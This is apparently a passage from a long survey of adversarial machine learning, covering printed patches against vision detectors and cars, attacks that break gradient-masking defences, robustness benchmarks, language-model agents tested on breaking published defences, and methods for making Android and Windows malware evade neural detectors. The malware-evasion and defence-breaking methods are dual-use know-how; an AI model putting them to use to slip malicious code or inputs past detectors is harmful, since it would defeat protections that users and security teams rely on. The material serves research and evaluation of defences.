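The stickers were made for one kind of sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a single printed picture that an attacker could put next to anything. They used EOT, but averaged over scenes and positions as well as transformations:

maximise over p the average over x, l and r of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))

Here A applies the transformation r to the patch p and pastes the result into the picture x at position l. The covered pixels can change by any amount. The universal perturbations of 2016 also worked on most pictures, but they altered every pixel, so they could not be applied as a sticker.

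In the best-known demonstration, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. A person still sees a banana next to an odd sticker. Brown and colleagues argue that these classifiers learn to pick out the most striking object, because they must give one label to a photograph that may show several things, and that the patch is more striking to the network than any real object. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

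Brown and colleagues made this patch using five networks whose weights they knew, including VGG16. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had no access to, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, so the abstract's claim that patches work "even when the patches are small" doesn't extend to an unknown system. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may have weakened the patch.

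An attacker can post an adversarial patch online for others to print, and can also disguise it. One patch made to look like a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect. Brown and colleagues write that many systems run without anyone checking each picture, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

### Classifiers and detectors

The road-sign results soon met a serious objection. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, but both sign classifiers took 32-by-32-pixel pictures that the researchers had cropped to the sign by hand. The classifier for US signs also had only three convolutional layers and one further layer, distinguished 17 kinds of sign, and was 91% accurate on unaltered test pictures.

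In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of altered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the original tests had largely avoided the problem of varying distance and angle, because tight cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of both. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so an adversarial pattern would have to work wherever it fell inside them.

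Lu and colleagues were right that the sign tests showed little about cars. But their own test showed only that the stickers Eykholt and colleagues had made for two small classifiers did not transfer to YOLO. It did not show whether stickers made for YOLO would work, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

Eykholt and colleagues partly answered the other criticisms. With roughly random crops, the stickers still produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. A sticker also made the much larger Inception v3 classify a microwave as a phone from nine of ten positions.

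Within two months, the critics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had made patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted the sticker attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. The adapted attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes until it falls below the detection threshold, and also averages over the sign's size and position in the scene.

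| Attack | Detector | Frames fooled, laboratory | Frames fooled, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

This showed that physical attacks on detectors were possible. But the attacks worked only up to about 30 feet, and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work.

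### Cars, drones and newer detectors

The most direct test on products came years later, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands. They reproduced three attacks meant to hide signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and generated each one on two public detectors. They then drove past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign.

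Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why hiding a sign from a car is hard. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds and then removed it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. A single detection therefore defeats an attack that hides the sign in most video frames. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack has a 95% chance of preventing each detection, the sign stays hidden throughout only 36% of the time. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier for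 the same reason, since one false detection may be enough.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without a memory for stop signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had one. Many of the other attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' hidden ones.

Other recent tests have favoured the attacker more. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian with a phone from a car moving at about 7 kilometres per hour. A detector found the pedestrian with over 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but did not find them at all when they held the printed patch. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked drones that follow a person by camera. A patterned umbrella fooled three commercial drone models, while a plain black one had no effect in ten repeated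 tests. A pattern made on a different tracking model failed against all the commercial drones, so the choice of pattern mattered. The tests with blank paper and a black umbrella show that the objects did not work merely by covering the target.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the same kind of control. It counts a patch as successful only on pictures where the model still finds the person when a plain grey patch is used instead. It compares eleven models, including vision-language models, which take a description in words and draw a box around the matching object. The vision-language models can be as vulnerable as conventional detectors. However, each patch was trained against the model it attacked, an advantage Wang and colleagues did not have with the cars.

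A success rate also depends on which views the testers include. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that many tests paste a patch onto a picture as if it always faced the camera, although a real patch may appear at a slant, partly hidden or too small to have an effect. The paper proposes reconstructing a real scene on a computer and mapping the conditions under which a fixed patch works.

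## Why the attacks still work and how well defended classifiers hold up

An image classifier with no defence is still easy to fool. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a ResNet-18 that labelled 94.98% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 18.72%, and PGD with the same ε reduced it to zero. Defended classifiers do better, but many published defences were much weaker than they looked.

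### Defences that hide their gradients

Defensive distillation had seemed secure because it made the attacker's gradients vanish. In early 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that most of the newest defences had a similar flaw. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they denied the attacker a usable gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the budget each paper had set.

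A defence can obfuscate its gradients in three ways, and each needs a different attack. The simplest is to include a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't move. But the rounded picture is almost the same as the original, so the attacker can pretend, for the gradient only, that rounding leaves the picture unchanged:

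∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at g(x)

Here g is the rounding and f is the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this method "backward pass differentiable approximation" (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps. The attacker must still use the real rounding when computing the classifier's output. Replacing the equivalent step in that computation too made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

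Other defences alter the picture or the network at random each time, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many runs with EOT, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. If a pixel's gradient is 3, −2 and 2 in three runs, the average is 1, so the attacker brightens the pixel, though they would have darkened it using the second run alone.

The third kind of defence cleans the picture in a long loop of network calculations. Backpropagating through the loop makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker therefore changes variables, writing the picture x as h(z), where h produces only pictures the loop leaves unchanged. The attack can then search over z without the loop's gradient.

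These attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. Three of those six papers had combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Its principle offered no protection, but flaws in practice made the theoretically best attack fail.

The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, and the new tests did not contradict the original claims.

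Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some pictures.

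The last sign is the easiest to interpret. With no limit on how much the picture may change, an attacker could replace it with one from another class, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack. The second sign had already appeared in 2016, when an attack built on a substitute model fooled a digit network trained on FGSM examples almost four times as often as a direct attack did. The list may not cover every case, and a defence that shows none of these signs can still fail.

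### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every research group chooses its own attacks, a weak test can make a weak defence look good. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a minimum test for all defences. It runs four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It needs no gradients, so it can expose a defence that hides them. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

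One of the PGD versions raises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, so a network can't weaken this attack just by scaling up its logits, as defensively distilled networks did.

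Croce and Hein also helped to set up RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. According to the paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications. In an example from the project's guide, a classifier tested on 50 photographs has 58% accuracy under plain PGD and 54% under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. The difference is only two photographs, but four points would matter in a ranking where neighbouring entries are often less than a point apart.

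A fixed set of attacks can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence. RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive tests are valuable but says they take a lot of time and can't be standardised. Instead, it generally accepts only classifiers that have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time and contain no optimisation loop. These restrictions exclude the three main sources of obfuscated gradients. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed classifier can submit it, and the ranking then uses the lower accuracy.

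### Robust accuracy in 2026

These are four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench in April 2026, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Trained for provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The highest-ranked classifier comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is only about a percentage point below that of the ordinary network in the table, so robustness no longer has to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures by much. But an attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Bartoldson and colleagues call the problem "still unsolved", since the best clean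 accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%.

Much of the improvement since 2017 came with more training data. Each of the ten highest-ranked classifiers includes a network trained on at least 20 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000, and the leader used 300 million. One training method listed on RobustBench reached 67.73% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images and 57.09% without them, the latter on a slightly deeper network.

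*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a record 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under L∞ AutoAttack, using a network with a billion parameters and a training set of a billion images. The best of the smaller ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 79.7% on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under attack. The attack budget on ImageNet was 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that photographs in 1,000 classes are almost as easy to defend as small pictures in ten.

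These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would have fooled the classifier. RobustBench lists several cases where a better attack lowered the reported accuracy.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best attack so far | How the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the network it was built on |
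| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | More runs of Square Attack |

MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top-ranked network, would lead the table if it were ranked by AutoAttack alone. The neural ODE defence is a more serious case, because the transfer attack left it with a lower robust accuracy than the network it modifies. That network scores 66.56% on its own, and under AutoAttack the modification appeared to add almost five points. A few published defences failed even the standard test, and four of them scored below 2%.

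For the classifier in the last row of the first table, a proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. The proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures and attacks fail on 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The leader's robust accuracy is known far less precisely. But this certainty comes with low accuracy, since the classifier mislabels more than half of unaltered pictures.

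### Language-model agents as attackers

Breaking a defence takes skill and patience, and researchers get little credit for breaking just one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break defences instead. These agents are language models that write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next.

The researchers started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 diverse defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these running, mostly because the code relied on outdated or poorly documented software. Some papers had more than one implementation, so this gave 51 real-world defences. They added 24 from a self-study course, for which experts had rewritten published defences to be as simple as possible.

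The agent received the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and had to return altered pictures. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it got this far on the 51 real-world defences:

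| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Write a function that takes a picture and returns class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Run FGSM, to check that the gradient is useful | 13 |
| Extend FGSM to PGD and break the defence | 11 |

The agent most often got stuck on old, complicated code before it could begin the attack. When it reached a step without a gradient, it sometimes substituted something useless, such as the sum of the input pixels. At the last stage, it never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Giving an agent a paper that described a successful attack on the defence didn't help much.

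Carlini and colleagues report higher results in the version presented at a conference in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences and 79% of the exercises, and several agents together broke 37% and 87%. So agents could defeat some published defences, but people had planned the attack for them.

The 37% should also be judged against a maximum that may be below 100%, because some of the surviving defences may work. For example, AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' network with an accuracy of 44.04%, slightly more than half its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so even that attack wouldn't count as breaking it. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

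### Patterns that people don't use

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) acknowledges. The linear explanation fits only part of the evidence. A second explanation, mentioned earlier as a reason for transfer, is that networks rely on faint predictive patterns that people don't use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed this explanation and tested it with a relabelling experiment.

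1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Use a small targeted perturbation to make a trained network label the picture "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Do the same for the rest of the training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and trucks as birds. The second network still labelled ordinary test pictures correctly far more often than by guessing. If adversarial perturbations were just quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

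This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Ilyas and colleagues controlled which patterns went with which labels. It shows that some adversarial perturbations carry real information about the class, but it doesn't show that all of them do or explain why people ignore these patterns.

Salvatore and colleagues accept the result but object to treating such patterns as legitimate, because they think doing so gives up on making machines see as people do. They also argue that fragile patterns can't be the whole cause, because robust networks differ from ordinary ones in the overall shape of their classes as well as in the patterns they use.

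### Fooling images and the dimension of a class

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, gave an early clue about that shape. It used evolutionary search and gradients to create images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that networks labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. These "fooling images" aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since there is no original picture whose true class the attacker has to preserve. But they show that the images a network assigns to a class can include a great many that no person would put there.

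Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far these classes extend. For a class c, they consider every possible picture to which the network gives that class with more than 90% probability:

{x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c. To collect samples, they start with random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, clip the pixels to the valid range, and stop once the probability passes 90%. This is much like a targeted PGD attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise.

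They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each independent direction:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because nearly all the spread is in one direction. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For the networks, this measure gives only a lower bound, because a reliable estimate in so many dimensions would need impossibly many samples.

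| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to the class by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the ordinary network's class extends in almost every possible direction. (The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 with 20, which seems to mix the two measures; the matching figure is 10.) The gap is even wider for ImageNet, where the participation ratio is above 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural photographs. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, gave similar results, even when the text was random letters.

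The photographs may not be a fair stand-in for human perception, though. People also recognise drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with added static, which can change every pixel slightly. The set of pictures a person would call a cat is therefore larger than a collection of cat photographs, and probably has a higher dimension. This difference seems very unlikely to close a gap of several hundredfold, but nobody has measured the dimension of the human set.

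Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension explains adversarial examples, because a class that extends in nearly all directions passes close to every picture. A random point in a room is usually closer to a large sheet than to a string. They work this out for a simplified case in which the class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Two random pixel values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds this much to the squared distance, so the missing directions contribute

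(D − d)/6

The squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid in CIFAR-10 space is about 500, almost as much as the 512 between two random images. It falls to about 50 if the ellipsoid is full-dimensional.

That is a large drop, but 50 is still far too much to explain the attacks. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared L2 distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, and Carlini and Wagner's smallest changes were much smaller. The simplified case shows why more dimensions should bring a class closer, but it doesn't predict how close an actual network's classes are.

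The evidence from actual networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy, and Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend among ImageNet networks. None of these networks had been trained specifically to have a lower dimension. They differed in design and training method, and adversarial training could have reduced the dimension and raised robust accuracy separately.

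Random pictures were also further from lower-dimensional classes, as the account predicts. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the distance and the dimension were both measured from the same searches. If a search has to move a noise picture only slightly to reach the class, the distance is small and the finished samples are almost as scattered as the noise they started from, so a short distance tends to produce a high measured dimension automatically.

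A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still produced only samples of unrecognisable noise, much like the fooling images of 2014. One with 71.07% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, though most of its samples were still noise. Those three classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Greater robustness had evidently made some of the network's classes look more like what people see.

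The two accounts may also be compatible, despite the objection from Salvatore and colleagues. If a network relies on faint patterns, an attacker can add the pattern for "cat" to almost any picture, so the network's cat class will lie close to almost every picture. Reliance on faint patterns could then be one cause of the high dimension. To test whether dimension itself matters, researchers would have to train networks specifically to lower it, without using adversarial examples, and see whether the networks become harder to attack.

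## The same attack on malware detectors

In June 2016, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who had helped invent the saliency map attack on digits, helped adapt it to malware. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) tested the adapted attack on Android apps.

### An app as a list of features

Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a public collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 features, which an analyst can extract without running the app. One feature might be whether the app asks to use the camera, and another whether its code contains a certain web address. Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all are 0, since the average malicious app has only 62 features.

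The researchers knew of no public detector that applied a neural network to features like these, so they trained their own. They report an accuracy of up to 97%, but a program that called every app harmless would score about 96%, so the error rates are more informative. The network missed 7.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless apps, slightly worse than DREBIN's original detector, which missed 6.1% and wrongly flagged 1%.

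### Adding one feature at a time

An attacker can brighten a pixel by any amount, but an app either has a feature or lacks it, so every change is a full step from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget is useless here, and Grosse and colleagues limited the number of changed features instead. The saliency map attack had already made full-step changes to digits.

Further restrictions were meant to keep the app working. The attack could add features but not remove them, much like the 2013 attack on PDF files. It could add only features from the manifest, a file in every Android app that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Adding a line to the manifest doesn't change the app's code. About 234,000 of the features come from the manifest.

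The attack was also limited to adding at most 20 features. Adding all 20 takes an average malicious app from 62 features to 82, which is not unusual, since about a quarter of malicious apps have more than 83.

The changed algorithm works on the feature list:

1. For each feature, compute how fast the network's probability for "harmless" rises as the feature goes up.
2. Among the manifest features that the app lacks, pick the one with the highest rate.
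3. If even that rate isn't positive, give up.
4. Otherwise change the feature from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the network now labels the app harmless, or if the attack has reached 20 features. Otherwise start again.

This is simpler than the attack on digits, which scored pairs of pixels. With only two classes, one rate per feature is enough.

Suppose an app lacks three features, and the probability of "harmless" changes with them at rates of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05. The first feature belongs to the code, so the attack has to skip it and add the second. This would raise the probability by 0.10 if the network were linear. Because the network is not linear, the actual rise may differ, and the attack recomputes all the rates after each addition.

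Grosse and colleagues write that keeping an altered input valid was a "significantly easier task in computer vision settings", where the altered picture only had to look the same to a person as the original. They rely on their choice of features to keep the altered apps working. Their experiments changed feature lists, and they don't report rebuilding an altered app and running it. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows malware detectors, calls this a feature-space attack, as opposed to a problem-space attack, which changes the program itself. It warns that the result of a feature-space attack may not correspond to a valid program. The manifest rule reduces that risk, since each added feature should need only an extra line in one file.

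### From 85% to 63%

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 trained networks, which differed in size and in the share of malware in each training batch. The table shows six of them. The attack's success rate covers only malware that the network had detected before the attack.

| Hidden layers | Malware in training batches | Malware missed before the attack | Success rate of the attack | Average features added |
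|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 units | 50% | 7.3% | 84.1% | 11.5 |
| 10 and 10 units | 40% | 9.7% | 55.9% | 16.1 |
| 200 and 10 units | 40% | 10.8% | 35.3% | 17.8 |
| 200 and 200 units | 30% | 9.7% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 200 and 200 units | 40% | 8.1% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
| 200 and 200 units | 50% | 6.4% | 69.4% | 13.5 |

The paper's introduction gives the result as "up to a 85% misclassification rate". This is the 84.1% in the first row, from the smallest network. The attack fooled a network of the same size much less often when its training batches contained less malware, so the top figure is weak evidence about detectors in general.

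*Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the study, gives 63% instead. The figure is lower because the paper concentrates on the design with two layers of 200 units, not because the attack had become weaker. The rates for that design run from about 63% to 69%, as they did in 2016. This is the fairer summary, because the researchers had picked that design for its balance of errors before the attack. A network with a 63% rate lets through about two-thirds of the malicious apps if the malware it already missed is included.

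The published version adds that the attack used only 89 of the manifest features. For each of the three networks, it added the same feature to more than 80% of the malware samples. A few additions therefore worked on most of the malware, rather like the universal patterns that fool a classifier on most photographs.

The saliency map attack had succeeded 97% of the time on digits. Grosse and colleagues had expected a lower rate on malware because of the restrictions. But comparing the two rates doesn't show how much harder the attack is when the program has to keep working, because the attack on digits could change up to 112 pixels and the attack on apps only 20 features.

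### Three attempts at a defence

Grosse and colleagues tried removing some of the detector's features so that the attacker would have fewer to change, but this usually made the attack more successful. When they trained a network only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. Keeping only the features that revealed most about the class also failed to help, and with 1,600 or fewer of them the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time. The researchers attribute this to each remaining feature having more influence on the answer.

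Defensive distillation did better, lowering the success rate to 38.5% in the best case. But it also made the detector miss more malware even without an attack, and it worked far less well than on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the reported success rate had fallen to about 5%. On images, distillation failed against the stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Some of the improvement on apps may likewise have come from vanishing gradients that stalled the attack. Grosse and colleagues didn't test an attack adapted to the defence.

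To test retraining, the researchers gave a trained network 20, 100 or 250 adversarial apps labelled as malware and trained it for one more round. With 100 apps, the attack's success rate against one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. The paper calls the benefit of retraining consistent, but these numbers hardly support that. In the main results, the attack's success rate against a network with the same design and training mix was 63%, 10 points lower than the 73% measured before retraining. If that gap comes from separate training runs, chance variation is larger than the 6-point benefit.

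### Malware drawn as a picture

Some malware classifiers work on images. A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, so software can draw each byte as a grey pixel and arrange the pixels in rows. Images of related programs often have similar textures. In *Security Through the Eyes of AI*, a survey of the method, Brosolo, Conti and colleagues (2025) explain that it is appealing because a convolutional network can find useful patterns in these images without help from a malware expert.

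When a malware detector works on images of malware, an attacker can use the ordinary pixel attacks. *ATMPA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that tiny perturbations of these images reduced the accuracy of several classifiers to 0%. The altered images also fooled other classifiers 74.1% of the time on average.

This would be a complete success in the photograph experiments, but here the pixels are also the program's instructions. Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, give an example with two neighbouring pixels whose values are 137 and 200. As bytes, they are an instruction to copy a value from one storage location to another. If an attack brightens the second pixel to 201, the instruction copies a value onto itself and does nothing. The change is too small to see in the picture, but the program no longer does the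 same thing.

Visual inspection therefore can't confirm that a change is valid, because the image can look unchanged even when the program is broken. In *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) point out that a valid change must leave the code executing as intended. They note that the method of Liu and colleagues can't guarantee this.

The easiest way to avoid damaging the program is to put the altered bytes where it never runs them, for instance at the end of the file. Benkraouda and colleagues object that a detector can simply remove such padding before it classifies the file. The padding may also fail to fool an image classifier. When Park and colleagues tested an earlier padding attack, one network's accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 83.2%.

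### Making the program work again

Park and colleagues left the original instructions unchanged and inserted extra ones that have no effect. They first made an adversarial picture with an ordinary pixel attack, ignoring whether the program would run. Then an algorithm inserted the extra instructions into the program to make its bytes match that picture as closely as possible. If the result didn't fool the classifier, they made a new picture and tried again. The table shows the share of programs that each classifier labelled correctly.

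| Classifier | Unaltered | Random do-nothing code | Guided, one round | Guided, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 85.1% | 20–30% | 44.4% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 86.6% | 20–30% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Inception v3 | 86.1% | 40–50% | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 99.0% | 80–85% | 2.0% | 0% |
| MalConv, which reads raw bytes | 99.0% | 80–90% | 57.9% | 0% |

The attackers had full access only to the first two classifiers, but the altered programs also transferred well to the others. Park and colleagues write that their method consistently beat random insertion, but a single guided round did worse than random insertion against the first two networks. Random insertion probably did well because each inserted byte moves all the later ones along, which shifts much of the image. Evidently, even an unskilled attacker could fool these image classifiers.

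The pictures came from two collections that contain only malware, one sorted into 25 families and the other into nine. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the classifier named the wrong family, not that it mistook the program for harmless software.

Benkraouda and colleagues attacked a network that separated malware from harmless programs and recognised 99% of the malware, though they had only about 150 harmless programs. Their attack left an eight-byte gap after each instruction and ran a Carlini–Wagner attack that could change only the pixels in the gaps. It then replaced the contents of each gap with the closest do-nothing code in L2 distance. If the network still detected the malware, the attack ran another round starting from the result.

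The attack fooled the network on 172 of 174 samples from one malware family, taking about 78 seconds for each. The programs were small, averaging 622 instructions, and the added code amounted to 35.8% of their original size. That percentage follows almost directly from the design, since adding eight bytes for each of 622 instructions comes to nearly 5,000 bytes, and the smaller pictures in this family have 13,824 pixels, of which 5,000 is about 36%.

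For programs with at least 200,000 instructions, the attack worked on nine of eleven samples and took about six hours for each. It did poorly on programs with very little code, which had too few places for additions. An attacker could use larger gaps, but that would make the file even larger.

Both methods are designed to preserve what the program does by keeping the original instructions intact and adding only instructions that have no effect. Neither paper reports running the altered malware to check this. Park and colleagues mention that neither of their collections includes complete file headers, which a computer needs to load a program. Benkraouda and colleagues took their malware from one of the same collections, which stores it as images, and left it to future work to check that the altered programs run.

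Later research counts an attack as successful only if the altered program still works. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires the altered file to remain executable and keep its malicious payload, a condition it calls "semantic integrity". *Q-MALDetect* (2026) describes a general shift from unrestricted changes to malware images to changes that preserve what the program does.

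Later work on detectors that monitor running programs also keeps the rule that an attacker may only add things. These detectors record a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. In *Tarallo* (2025), the attacker may add calls to the sequence but may not delete or modify existing ones, because the malware depends on them.

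## Why images were the easier setting

The attacks on malware classifiers needed restrictions that the attacks on digit classifiers did not, such as only adding features and never removing them. The usual explanation, that images are easier to attack, combines three claims: an attacker can alter a picture more freely, the result is almost always a valid picture, and anyone can see whether it still shows the same thing. The table compares images with four other kinds of input on these points.

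| Input | Smallest change | Can gradients reach the input? | What makes an altered input invalid | How to check its true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | One step in one pixel value | Yes | A value outside 0 to 255 | Look at it |
| Audio | One step in one value of the signal | Yes | A value outside the format's range | Listen to it |
| Text | One character or word | Only as far as the numbers that stand for each word | Broken grammar or nonsense | Read it |
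| Programs | One instruction or file entry | Usually not | The program no longer works | Run it and test what it does |
| Tables | One entry | Only with some models | An entry or combination that breaks the data's rules | Ask someone who knows the data |

### Easier to alter

Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient in small steps. An image also has many pixels, so changes that hardly matter on their own can add up, as they do in FGSM.

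Text offers much less of either advantage. No word lies 1% of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". Language networks do turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar words have similar embeddings. An attacker can compute gradients with respect to those numbers, but a small change to one word's embedding usually doesn't produce the embedding of another word. The closest equivalent of an FGSM step would be to replace every word with one that has a similar embedding. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* because the resulting sentences would look odd to a reader.

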